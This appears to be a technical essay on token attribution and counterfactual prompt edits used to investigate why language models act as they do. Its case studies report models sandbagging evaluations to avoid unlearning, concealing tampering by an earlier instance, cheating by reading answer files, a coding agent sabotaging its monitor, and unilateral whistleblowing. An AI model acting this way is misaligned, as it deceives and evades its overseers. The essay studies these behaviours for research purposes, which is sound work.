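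Cohen-Wang and colleagues distinguish contributive attribution, which finds what caused a statement, from corroborative attribution, which finds what supports it. If a model misreads a sentence and gives a wrong answer, a faithful method should give that sentence a high score, even though it doesn't support the answer. If a model answers from what it learned in training, a faithful method should give the supporting passage a low score, even though an annotator would mark it as support.

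*TokenShapley* (Xiao, Zhu and colleagues, 2025) reports gains of 11–23% in accuracy on two attribution benchmarks. The method finds context tokens whose preceding text resembles the text before a chosen response token, lets them vote on what that token should be, and computes Shapley values for the vote. A context token can receive positive credit only if it is the same token as the one in the response. This is a sensible way to find where an answer appears in a text, but the Shapley values measure each token's contribution to the vote, not how the language model's output changes when part of the prompt is missing.

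In *How Context Attribution Handles What the Model Already Knows*, Trinh, Zhu and Szyller (2026) measured how well these scores predict the effects of removals. For Llama 3 8B, TokenShapley had an LDS of 0.12 to 0.39 on three datasets, compared with 0.87 to 0.97 for ContextCite. TokenShapley may be useful for checking facts, but its scores are poor evidence of what influenced the model. The agreement between SPEX and human annotators in an earlier section is likewise evidence of plausibility.

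### Tests that favour methods like themselves

Trinh and colleagues also found that the best method depended on the kind of removal the test used. The table shows their results for Qwen3 8B. "Fall" is the drop in the response's log-probability after removing the highest-scoring part of the context. AttriBoT (2024) is a faster approximation of leave-one-out, and TracLLM combines similar scores with a search through long texts.

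| Method | HotpotQA: fall | HotpotQA: LDS | CNN/DailyMail: fall | CNN/DailyMail: LDS |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ContextCite | 45.20 | 0.87 | 51.86 | 0.94 |
| AttriBoT | 92.24 | 0.85 | 104.86 | 0.87 |
| TracLLM | 88.65 | 0.81 | 87.21 | 0.74 |
| TokenShapley | 3.47 | 0.12 | 12.98 | 0.31 |

AttriBoT did best on tests that removed one part, and ContextCite did best on tests that removed random sets. Trinh and colleagues attribute this to how the methods work. No method can beat exact leave-one-out on the first test, because it ranks the parts by the quantity that the test measures. ContextCite fits its scores to the effects of random removals, and LDS, the second test, measures how well scores predict such effects.

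The same circularity affects other comparisons. HETA did best on several deletion tests. Its paper describes these tests as independent of the method, but one term of HETA's score already measures the effect of masking each token. *Attention Consistency for LLMs Explanation* (2025) tests an attention-based method by blocking attention to the chosen tokens instead of deleting them. A good result in such a test shows that the scores predict the effect of one kind of removal. To show that they predict more than that, researchers would have to repeat the test with a kind of removal that the method doesn't use.

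Another problem with deletion tests is that they give the model unnatural inputs. A common objection is that we can't tell whether the output changed because information was missing or because the input looked strange. Hase and colleagues reject this objection because, for a given trained model, only the replaced tokens changed. They object instead that accidents of training affect the test result, just as they affect scores based on unfamiliar mask tokens.

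One study measured the effect of unnatural inputs by comparing ordinary BERT classifiers with classifiers also trained on shortened inputs. For each text, a random search tried up to about 1,000 sets of tokens and kept the one with the best test result. On BoolQ, a set of yes-or-no questions, the search reached a comprehensiveness of 55.8 points for the ordinary classifiers and 31.6 for those also trained on shortened inputs. Both kinds of classifier solved the same task, so much of the higher figure probably came from the ordinary classifiers' unstable responses to unnatural inputs.

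Random search also beat LIME, a popular method that fits a linear model to altered inputs, in 9 of 10 comparisons on sufficiency. A method can therefore score well by searching for token sets that do well on the test, without explaining how the model uses those tokens.

### What does AT2 show about attention?

Attention weights can predict the effects of removals well if we first learn which heads to trust. Cohen-Wang, Chuang and Madry (2025), in *Learning to Attribute with Attention*, call their method AT2. It scores a source $s$, which can be a token or a sentence, as

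$$\tau_s = \sum_{\ell, r} \theta_{\ell r}\, a_{\ell r}(s),$$

where $a_{\ell r}(s)$ is the attention that the generated tokens give to the source in head $r$ of layer $\ell$. The weight $\theta_{\ell r}$ is the same for all prompts. AT2 learns these weights by predicting how random removals change the probability of a response.

Training used 2,000 examples with 32 removals each, or about 64,000 model runs. Scoring a new response then takes less than half the time of one run, while fitting a separate linear model to each prompt needs at least 32 runs for similar results. Including training, the method therefore uses less total compute after about 2,000 prompts.

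The researchers tested AT2 on Llama-3.1-8B, Phi-3.5-mini and a DeepSeek reasoning model. They measured the LDS and the fall in log-probability after removing the top five sources. AT2 was about as good as the separate linear models and consistently better than gradients or attention averaged over all heads. It did well on Phi-3.5-mini, where averaged attention did poorly. Weights learned from general instructions worked about as well as weights learned from the task itself.

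Plain attention scores therefore fail partly because they treat all heads alike. Mahapatra, Agarwal and colleagues (2025) also found in *RCSTAT* that a few heads can be enough. They selected 2% of the heads using the query-key matches before the softmax, without training on removals, and reported 2–3% gains in attribution accuracy.

AT2's evidence about which heads matter comes from removals, and its tests use removals too, so it doesn't show that attention alone explains a model's output. A head that was informative in the training examples may also behave differently on an unusual prompt.

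The formula also includes only attention from the generated tokens to the sources, so it can't account for information that the model has moved between parts of the prompt. Like raw attention, AT2 would credit token B in the copying model. Its good results suggest that this kind of movement mattered little in the tested tasks, or that the tests seldom detected it. Cohen-Wang and colleagues add that attention reflects all the likely outputs. If the model gives "cat" a probability of 0.5 and "dog" 0.4, it probably attends to evidence for both, even if it writes "cat".

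### When the model already knows the answer

A passage can support an answer and still get a score near 0, because the model would have given the same answer without it. Trinh and colleagues use the example of a manual that says a command works in an older version of a programming library. If the model learned this in training, removing the passage changes little. As with "Paris" and the tower, two sources support the same answer, but here one of them is in the model's weights, where no change to the prompt can remove it. Shapley values don't solve this, because the scores of all the passages must add up to 0 if the model gives the answer with the same probability without any context as with all of it.

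Trinh and colleagues fine-tuned three models on a collection of cybersecurity texts. Before and after fine-tuning, they used four attribution methods to rank six passages for each of 1,987 questions. Three passages came from that collection and three from texts not used in fine-tuning. Agreement between the before and after rankings ranged from 0.34 to 0.56, on a scale where 1 means identical and the top ranks count most. Two random orders of six passages would score about 0.3, so some of the rankings agreed only slightly more than chance.

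They also used the scores to guess whether each passage contributed through the prompt or through knowledge in the weights. The best accuracy was 52%, where chance is 50%.

Trinh and colleagues conclude that the methods are unfaithful when the model already has the knowledge. That conclusion is too strong if a score is meant to show the effect of a passage's text. Fine-tuning produces a different model that may rely less on some passages, in which case faithful scores should change. Comparing its scores with those of a model fine-tuned on unrelated texts would show how much of the change comes from the new knowledge. The labels in the second test are also imperfect, because a model can still use the text of a passage it was trained on.

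The results show that a low score can mean either that the passage is irrelevant or that the model already knows the information in it. Running the model without any context helps distinguish these cases. If the model still gives the right answer, a low score is no reason to discard the passage as evidence.

### A proof that some questions need direct tests

Even if we calculate a score exactly, it may not answer the question we care about. Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues (2022), in *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution*, proved this for questions such as whether an output would rise or fall if we increased one input slightly. A rule that answers from the score alone has two success rates: $p_1$, its lowest probability of being right for any model of the first kind, and $p_2$, the same for the second kind. The theorem states that

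$$p_1 + p_2 \le 1.$$

Guessing with a coin reaches 1, so no rule has a better guarantee than guessing. The theorem has three conditions:

- The scores are complete and linear. Linear means that if the model is a sum of functions of one input each, every input's score depends only on its own function. SHAP and integrated gradients meet both requirements.
- The input can vary continuously around its current value, and the reference puts some weight outside the range that the question is about.
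- The class of possible models is rich enough to combine the behaviour in question inside that range with simple piecewise linear behaviour outside it. Neural networks of moderate size usually are.

Suppose the input is 0, the reference is 2, and we want to know how the output changes between −1 and 1. For a model with one input, completeness fixes the score at $f(0) - f(2)$. The following three models are each linear between 1 and 2.

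| Output between −1 and 1 | $f(0)$ | $f(2)$ | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rises: $f(z) = z$ | 0 | −1 | 1 |
| Falls: $f(z) = -z$ | 0 | −1 | 1 |
| Stays constant: $f(z) = 0$ | 0 | −1 | 1 |

The score is 1 in all three cases, so we can't use it to determine which model we have. We could also produce any other score by changing $f(2)$, without changing the model within the range we care about. Linearity extends the argument to models with more inputs, because we can choose models whose output depends on only one of them.

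The scores still correctly divide the difference between the output and the reference, so the theorem doesn't prove them wrong. The theorem also doesn't apply to models known to be linear, and gradients remain reliable for sufficiently small changes.

The guarantee covers every model in the class, so trained models could still be easier to interpret. Bilodeau and colleagues tested this with networks trained on five tabular and three image datasets, but did not test language models. SHAP and integrated gradients were close to guessing in almost all cases, both at choosing a direction of change and at detecting inputs that affect the output. Gradients and LIME sometimes did much better on the tabular data, but no method did well on images.

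The proof assumes continuous inputs, such as the coordinates of an embedding, although Bilodeau and colleagues say that it extends to inputs that can take enough distinct values. Removing a whole token is a different case, because a token is either present or absent. But even then, as the example of "Paris" and the tower showed, a token's Shapley value isn't enough to determine the effect of removing only that token.

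Direct testing avoids the problem because it measures the change in question. Bilodeau and colleagues consider whether an input has any effect within a range of width $\delta$. They assume that the output changes by at most $L$ per unit of input, and that any real effect reaches at least $\varepsilon$. Testing $n$ random values in the range then detects an effect with probability

$$1 - \left(1 - \frac{2\varepsilon}{L\delta}\right)^n$$

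and never reports one that doesn't exist. With $L = 1$, $\delta = 0.05$ and $\varepsilon = 0.01$, five values give a 92% chance of detection. The cost grows exponentially with the number of inputs that we vary together, and their example with ten inputs needs about 20,000 model runs. A question about a single word in a prompt is usually much cheaper to test. To find out whether a person's name affected a piece of legal advice, we can replace the name and compare the answers, without dividing credit among all the other words.

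## What can token attribution show when a model's behaviour is investigated?

Investigators can use token scores to decide which parts of a long context to test first. The scores can't show why a model acted as it did, because the same sentence can score highly whether the model misread it, followed it as an instruction or acted on a motive. To distinguish these explanations, investigators mainly rely on counterfactual prompt edits, in which they change the prompt, sample new responses and check whether the behaviour changes.

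*Why did my model do that?* (Singh, Kroiz and colleagues, 2026) starts with the example of a company that finds its coding agent has put a bug into the code that monitors the agent. The agent may be scheming, which means secretly working against its developers, or it may have made a mistake, and each calls for a different response. Investigators need to know which part of the context led to the action, such as the user's request, a tool result or a stored note. They also need to know whether the cause was confusion, an instruction or a motive, which here means a simple factor that predicts what the model does across many versions of a situation.

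*Auditing Agent Actions through Query-Conditioned Attribution* (2026) builds a benchmark around four questions about an agent's behaviour: which policy an action was based on, where the values in a tool call came from, how a failure spread, and what led to unsafe behaviour. Token scores are best suited to tracing the values in a tool call, because a value such as an account number usually has an identifiable source in the text.

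### How a token score can wrongly clear or blame a model

Suppose the agent deleted a check from the monitoring code after reading two files, each containing an instruction to remove slow checks. Either instruction alone would have been enough, so leave-one-out gives both a score of 0, as with "Paris" and the tower. Investigators could then wrongly conclude that nothing in the context prompted the deletion and blame the model's own motives.

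An attribution score can also lead investigators to clear a model wrongly. Suppose the context contains a harmless comment about response times, and the hidden state at the end of that comment contains information from an earlier passage about how the monitor catches the agent. An attention-based score may credit the comment. Investigators could then conclude that the agent was only trying to speed up the code, even though the passage about the monitor caused the deletion.

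Even a correct attribution score doesn't show a model's motive. Singh and colleagues studied a maths test that came with a documentation file. According to the file, a model that scored above 50% would undergo unlearning, which removes skills, instead of being considered ready for deployment. DeepSeek R1 sandbagged, meaning it deliberately did badly, in 60.5% of runs. The passage about the threshold would deserve the same high attribution score whether R1 was protecting itself from unlearning or took the passage as a hint that the user wanted a poor result.

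R1's written reasoning often showed confusion about what the user wanted, so the researchers edited the materials to make clear that the user was not asking for a low score. One edit removed a sentence about deployment and labelled the threshold as a note for developers. Another moved the threshold to a list of past changes, under a heading for removed content. Together, the edits reduced sandbagging from 60.5% to 4.2% in R1 and from 31.6% to 0% in OpenAI's o3.

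Singh and colleagues conclude that confusion explains nearly all of the sandbagging. This is the most plausible reading, but it assumes the models still took the threat of unlearning seriously after the edits. If R1 understood "removed" to mean that the threat no longer applied, a model protecting itself would also have stopped sandbagging.

### Why did Kimi K2.5 warn investors?

Singh and colleagues first called this kind of investigation model incrimination and later renamed it model forensics. In their most detailed case, Kimi K2.5, a Chinese open-weight model, had to improve an email asking investors for money. A legal review in the company's files revealed that its main client was a government agency in Myanmar that used the product to track the Rohingya, a persecuted minority. In 65% of runs, Kimi added a warning about this to the email, which the researchers counted as whistleblowing.

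The table shows how often Kimi warned the investors after various changes to the prompt or files.

| Change | Whistleblowing |
|---|---|
| None | 65% |
| Routine content replaces the surveillance content | 0% |
| Ethical content removed: the product tracks vehicles, not people | 35% |
| No mention that the email is part of an automated workflow | 51% |
| Added statement that investors face no risk | 54% |
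| Added statement that the company's operations are lawful | 56% |
| Added warning that disclosure would probably ruin the company | 57% |
| Sweden replaces Myanmar | 59% |
| Several factors removed together | about 3% |

The fall to 0% shows that the surveillance content was necessary for the behaviour. But that content combines harm to people, legal problems and risks to investors, so a high score for the whole passage would not show which of these mattered. Removing the ethical content reduced whistleblowing more than the other narrower edits did, but about half of it remained.

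Singh and colleagues call ethical concerns the largest single driver, but another of their experiments produced a bigger change by keeping the files the same and varying only who would receive the email. Kimi disclosed the surveillance in 88% of emails to the company's board, 65% to investors, 29% to a reporter, 23% to a regulator and 11% to landlords. Replacing investors with landlords lowered the rate by 54 percentage points, compared with 30 for removing the ethical content. Which cause ranks first depends on what the researchers replace each one with, just as a token's score depends on its reference.

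Kimi disclosed the surveillance to investors more often than to reporters, which also counts against a purely ethical motive. A model trying only to expose the surveillance should have told reporters at least as often. Kimi's disclosures seem to have been partly meant to protect people about to make a financial decision.

Kimi's own explanations depended on how the researchers asked for them. When it had to justify each change to the email, it cited investor protection and legal compliance more often than ethics. When it had to rank its motives, it usually put human rights first. In a forced choice about why it had told investors in particular, it chose protecting the recipient in all 70 cases.

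### A factor that matters only when others are gone

Replacing Myanmar with Sweden lowered whistleblowing by only 6 points in the original prompt. An investigator who tested one factor at a time would probably have dismissed the country as irrelevant. The researchers then repeated the change after removing several other factors, including the ethical and legal triggers. They did this with and without a sentence about misrepresentation, in which the company's current investor materials described its relationship with the client only as "regional security services".

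| Other factors already removed | Myanmar | Sweden |
|---|---|---|
| Misrepresentation sentence kept | 18% | 13% |
| Misrepresentation sentence removed | 19% | 3% |

Removing only the sentence raises the rate from 18% to 19%, and changing only the country lowers it by 5 points. Doing both lowers it by 15, so the country and the sentence are partly redundant. If we take the rates at face value, leave-one-out gives the country 5 points and the sentence −1. The Shapley value averages each one's effect with the other intact and with the other altered, which gives the country (16 + 5)/2 = 10.5 points and the sentence (10 − 1)/2 = 4.5.

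The country's Shapley value of 10.5 shows that the country matters, but none of the researchers' edits had an effect of that size. Changing the country lowered the rate by 6, 5 or 16 points, depending on what else the prompt contained. An additive score gives the country a single number, so it predicts the same fall every time. The interaction score, 18 − 19 − 13 + 3 = −11, shows the redundancy that the separate scores do not show.

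The effect of a statement can also depend on the wider scenario, so a score from one scenario may not hold in another. A general assurance that everything was lawful lowered whistleblowing from 62% to 33% in a scenario where a company's technology helped to move people off land for government building projects. In a scenario about selling nicotine to young adults, legal assurances lowered it by at most 9 percentage points.

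### DeepSeek R1 and a note from an earlier instance

In another test, DeepSeek R1 had to complete a maths evaluation and report anything suspicious. Its files included a note supposedly written by an earlier instance of R1. In it, the instance explained that it had replaced the questions with easy ones so that nobody could assess the model for use in autonomous weapons. R1 concealed the tampering in 46.9% of runs.

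The researchers then attributed the note to a whistleblowing employee. The stated reason for the tampering was still the weapons programme, but R1's rate of deception fell by a factor of six, to 7.4%, compared with a factor of at most two for the other models. Singh and colleagues conclude that R1 was mainly trying to stay consistent with its own earlier behaviour, which the researchers had invented when they wrote the note.

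They also tested two simpler explanations. If R1 had thought that the note was outside the scope of the question, it should have failed to report the note whatever the reason for the tampering. But when the earlier instance had tampered "for fun", R1 concealed the tampering in only 1 of 86 runs. If R1 had trusted its own notes more, its reasoning should have expressed more doubt about the employee's note. But it expressed doubt at similar rates, 12.2% for the earlier instance and 16.6% for the employee.

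R1's reasoning partly supports the consistency explanation. R1 often argued that it was the same model as the earlier instance and should therefore act the same way. When the researchers repeatedly resampled sentences about the earlier instance's identity until they stayed out of the reasoning, deception fell from 46.9% to 33.0%. Changing the note's author reduced deception much more, so these sentences account for only part of the effect. Deception also fell sharply without the line "I hope you understand why I did this". A high token score for "another instance of me" would have identified the right words, but it could not have shown whether they mattered because of consistency or trust.

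The cause of a model's behaviour can be in its own earlier reasoning. In a number-guessing test, Kimi K2.5 cheated in 6 of 99 runs by reading the file that contained the answer. When researchers had it continue from the first paragraph of reasoning in one of the runs where it cheated, it cheated in 25 of 29 runs. The prompt was the same, so token attribution can explain the difference only if it also scores the tokens in that paragraph.

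*Model Incrimination* (2026), the follow-up paper, studies six test environments. Investigators read the model's reasoning to form hypotheses, then edit the environment to test them. Nobody can directly observe the true motive, so the paper relies on agreement between independent experiments. It concludes that Kimi K2 Thinking takes shortcuts because it tends to avoid effort. The paper found no evidence that the model thought it was going against the user's wishes, but confounding factors limited confidence in that result.

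The environments are artificial, which is another reason for caution. *How to design environments for understanding model motives* (2026), a companion to the earlier post, warns that such tests can be contrived in many ways. Kimi K2.5 sometimes mentioned that the funding email might be a test, but it blew the whistle about as often in those runs as in the others.

### CHIVE: prompt edits on a large scale

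Manual investigations like these take a lot of work. Karvonen, Ong and colleagues (2026), in *Would this change your answer?*, automated them with a system called CHIVE (Counterfactual Hypothesis Investigation Via Edits). The study, published in August 2026 by researchers from Anthropic and its fellows programme, used mostly real conversations between people and chatbots. CHIVE has four steps:

1. It runs the model under study on many prompts and samples 30 responses to each.
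2. An investigator model flags unexpected behaviour and writes a yes-or-no question that defines it.
3. An agent tries 5 to 15 prompt edits. For each edit, it samples 30 new responses, and another model answers the yes-or-no question for every response.
4. A judge model rates how well the experiments support the proposed explanation.

In one case, Google's Gemma 3 27B was asked to explain a short function for generating random numbers. Its two parameters were named "max" and "min", but "max" was misleading because the function could return numbers above it. Gemma described the range of possible outputs incorrectly in 26 of 30 responses. After the agent renamed the parameters "a" and "b", Gemma made this mistake in 1 of 30. An investigation costs about $1 to $2, not counting the cost of running the model under study.

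The researchers used these experiments to evaluate three tools that read a model's hidden states, or activations. An activation oracle is a model trained to answer questions about hidden states, a natural-language autoencoder describes a hidden state in words, and a sparse autoencoder splits a hidden state into features. A predictor model, with or without one of these tools, read the original conversation and estimated whether a particular edit would change the behaviour.

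The table gives the results for 1,294 proposed edits to Gemma's prompts. The score is the probability that the predictor ranks a randomly chosen edit that worked above one that did not, so guessing would give 0.5.

| Information available | Claude Opus 4.8 | GPT-5.5 | Gemini 3.1 Pro |
|---|---|---|---|
| Conversation only | 0.814 | 0.819 | 0.793 |
| With activation oracle | 0.810 | 0.810 | 0.784 |
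| With natural-language autoencoder | 0.808 | 0.812 | 0.654 |
| With sparse autoencoder | 0.812 | 0.809 | 0.746 |

None of the tools helped any of the predictors, and two made Gemini's predictions considerably worse. The tools often described both the edited part of the prompt and the behaviour, but rarely the connection between them. The natural-language autoencoder explicitly described the causal link for only three of 479 edits that changed the behaviour.

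A reading at a particular word can mislead. Gemma had to use a tool for the streaming site Twitch and entered "xqc" as the channel, although the user had not named one. It had copied the name from the default settings of an unrelated tool, and changing that default removed the behaviour. But the autoencoder's descriptions at "xqc" referred to famous streamers, so the predictor's explanation was that Gemma had recalled a well-known name.

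In the other example, Gemma wrote a story about an actor's secret charity work for the headline "Gilligans Island Star Gave The Crew More Than Expected". Replacing "Crew" with "Fans" removed the charity theme, but the description of the hidden state at "Crew" mentioned only a 1960s television show. The information a tool finds at a word's position is therefore not a reliable guide to that word's effect on the output.

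Karvonen and colleagues did not test token attribution methods, so their results do not show that token scores would fail too. They also excluded tools that change the prompt or the model's internals, because using one could come close to running the experiment whose result the predictor had to predict. This would rule out leave-one-out.

Investigators can also ask the model whether an edit would change its behaviour. In a test with planted hints, Qwen3-8B almost always answered yes before training, whether or not the hint had mattered. Training on CHIVE's experiments made its predictions much better. But a different model trained on the same data about Qwen predicted Qwen's behaviour just as well, so the results gave no evidence that Qwen used special access to its own internal states.

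### What do system cards use?

Anthropic's system card for Claude Opus 4.6 (2026), which describes the model's abilities and safety tests, lists activation oracles, attribution graphs and sparse autoencoder features among the methods used in its alignment assessment. Of these, attribution graphs are closest to token attribution, but they can miss tokens that mainly direct attention, such as "National" in the acronym example.

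Anthropic's system card for Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5 (2026) reports that Mythos 5 sometimes takes reckless actions to further a user's goals, and uses interpretability results to support the claim that the model is aware at the time that these actions are transgressive. These results could be important evidence about the model's state, but they do not show whether the awareness affected the actions.

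System cards also include simple prompt comparisons. Anthropic's system card for Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 (2026) reports that safety instructions in the system prompt on claude.ai improved how Mythos 5.1 handled harmful requests. This comparison measures the effect of the instructions as a whole, which a developer needs to know before deciding whether to include them, but it does not show which sentence helped.

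The authors of the CHIVE study give several reasons why their negative result may not carry over to system cards:

- CHIVE studies behaviour that researchers can check with a prompt edit, whereas system cards often use interpretability tools because no clean test is available.
- Most behaviours in CHIVE are fairly simple, such as coding mistakes. More sophisticated behaviour, such as writing code to fool a grader, may have clearer internal representations.
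- System cards often make claims about what a model knew or believed, not about what would have changed its behaviour.
- Investigators may concentrate on cases where a tool gives an unusually specific or surprising result, which could be more informative than the average case.

These differences only partly protect the claims in system cards. Karvonen and colleagues discuss the claim that a model regarded its bypass of a permission system as legitimate. This is reassuring only if the model would not have bypassed the system had it regarded the bypass as illegitimate, which is a counterfactual claim. They recommend treating causal claims based on these tools as suggestive evidence, and suggest that system cards separate what the tools revealed from what a reader could have learned from the transcript alone.

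### A working procedure

Before attributing a behaviour to tokens, investigators need a yes-or-no definition of it that stays the same for every version of the prompt. They also have to decide which parts of the context can receive credit, and whether to keep the model's earlier text or have the model regenerate it. Regenerating it is usually better if they want to know what would have prevented the action.

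The test should also stay close to the original incident. *Characterizing When Language Models Take Harmful Actions to Protect Their Assigned Goals* (2026) studies agents that can preserve a goal only by taking a harmful action. They took the harmful action 45.3% of the time when the prompt stated the facts and the action, 25.4% when they had to infer the action, and 2.8% when they also had to find the facts. In a simpler setting, requiring a tool call instead of a written description raised the rate of harmful actions from 47.8% to 73.8%. Testing a model on a short summary of an incident may therefore produce behaviour that has little to do with the original case.

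Token scores that take little compute are useful for choosing what to edit in a long context. *AgentWatcher* (2026), a monitor for prompt injections, averages the attention from an agent's action to each earlier token. Some tokens of a malicious instruction can score low, so the monitor also keeps the text around the highest-scoring tokens. If the agent's attention weights are not available, it uses those of another model, but these show how the other model processes the text. A low score is not enough to rule out a passage. Chen and colleagues found that attribution is difficult when the cause lies far back in the context or works through several steps. It makes sense to also test some low-scoring passages and anything the model mentions in its reasoning.

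The edits should cover meaningful spans, such as a sentence, an instruction or a fact that appears in several places. Replacing a span in more than one way helps separate the effect of removing it from the effect of the replacement. For each version, investigators sample new responses and compare how often the behaviour occurs. They then test the most important edits in combination. Four edits, each either made or not, give 16 combinations. Sampling each combination 30 times takes 480 runs, which is often feasible. Ten edits give 1,024 combinations, so investigators have to select which ones to test.

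Finally, investigators have to check what an edit changed. In the sandbagging test, Singh and colleagues first added a sentence explaining that they wanted to measure R1's maximum ability. R1 still sandbagged in 34.9% of runs. Its reasoning showed that it often acknowledged the sentence but gave more weight to the threshold in the documentation. Without reading the reasoning, they might have concluded that confusion was not the main cause.

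An edit can also introduce a new cause. When the researchers presented the number-guessing test as a casual game, cheating by Kimi K2 Thinking fell from 76.8% to 56.5%. But the model also more often treated the task as a puzzle with a hidden trick, which probably encouraged cheating, so the fall may understate the effect of the original test framing. In the funding-email case, a similar check supported the edit. When the product tracked vehicles instead of people, Kimi no longer cited human rights to justify its changes, and it cited ethics in 26% of cases, down from 84%.

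### How many samples does an edit need?

A behaviour rate from a limited number of samples is uncertain. If a behaviour occurs at rates $p_1$ and $p_2$ in two versions of a prompt, and we sample each version $n$ times, the standard error of the difference is approximately

$$\sqrt{\frac{p_1(1-p_1) + p_2(1-p_2)}{n}}.$$

A difference of about two standard errors or more is unlikely to be due to chance alone. The table applies the formula to rates from the funding-email case, assuming 30 samples per version as in CHIVE. The last column shows how many samples per version would be needed for the same difference to equal two standard errors.

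| Rates compared | Standard error | Difference in standard errors | Samples needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 65% and 35% (ethical content removed) | 12.3 points | 2.4 | about 20 |
| 65% and 59% (country changed in original prompt) | 12.5 points | 0.5 | about 520 |
| 18% and 13% (country changed, sentence kept) | 9.3 points | 0.5 | about 420 |
| 19% and 3% (country changed, sentence removed) | 7.8 points | 2.0 | about 30 |

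With 30 samples, we could be fairly confident that the ethical content mattered, but we could learn almost nothing from a 5-point difference. We couldn't conclude that the country had no effect, because the data would also be compatible with a moderate one. The sample sizes in the last column are minimums, and investigators would need about twice as many samples to have an 80% chance of finding a real difference of the given size.

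The formula is less reliable for rare behaviour. A rate of 3% in 30 samples is a single response. If the behaviour occurs in 6 of 30 responses to one version and 1 of 30 to the other, an exact test gives a p-value of about 0.10, meaning that a gap at least this large would occur about 10% of the time if the edit had no effect.

Estimating an interaction takes more data than estimating a single effect. Changing the country lowered whistleblowing by 5 points when the misrepresentation sentence was present and by 16 points when it was absent. These effects differ by 11 points, but with 30 samples for each of the four versions, the standard error of that difference would be about 12 points. Investigators would need roughly 150 samples per version for the difference to reach two standard errors.

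Smaller samples can be enough for other purposes, such as creating training data. *Training Language Models for Introspective Oversight* (2026) uses CHIVE for this with only 10 responses per version. It selects some edits because they changed the behaviour by at least 50 percentage points and others because they changed it by at most 10. If the true rate is 50% and an edit has no effect, 10 samples per version still give a 4% chance of a difference of at least 50 points, compared with about 0.01% for 30 samples. A few wrong labels may do little harm among thousands of training examples, but in an investigation, a single wrong result could lead investigators to wrongly blame or clear a model.

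Trying many edits also increases the risk of a false positive. If none of 15 edits has a real effect and the tests are independent, there is about a 50% chance that at least one difference exceeds two standard errors. Investigators should therefore repeat the most striking comparisons with new samples for both the edited and original prompts.
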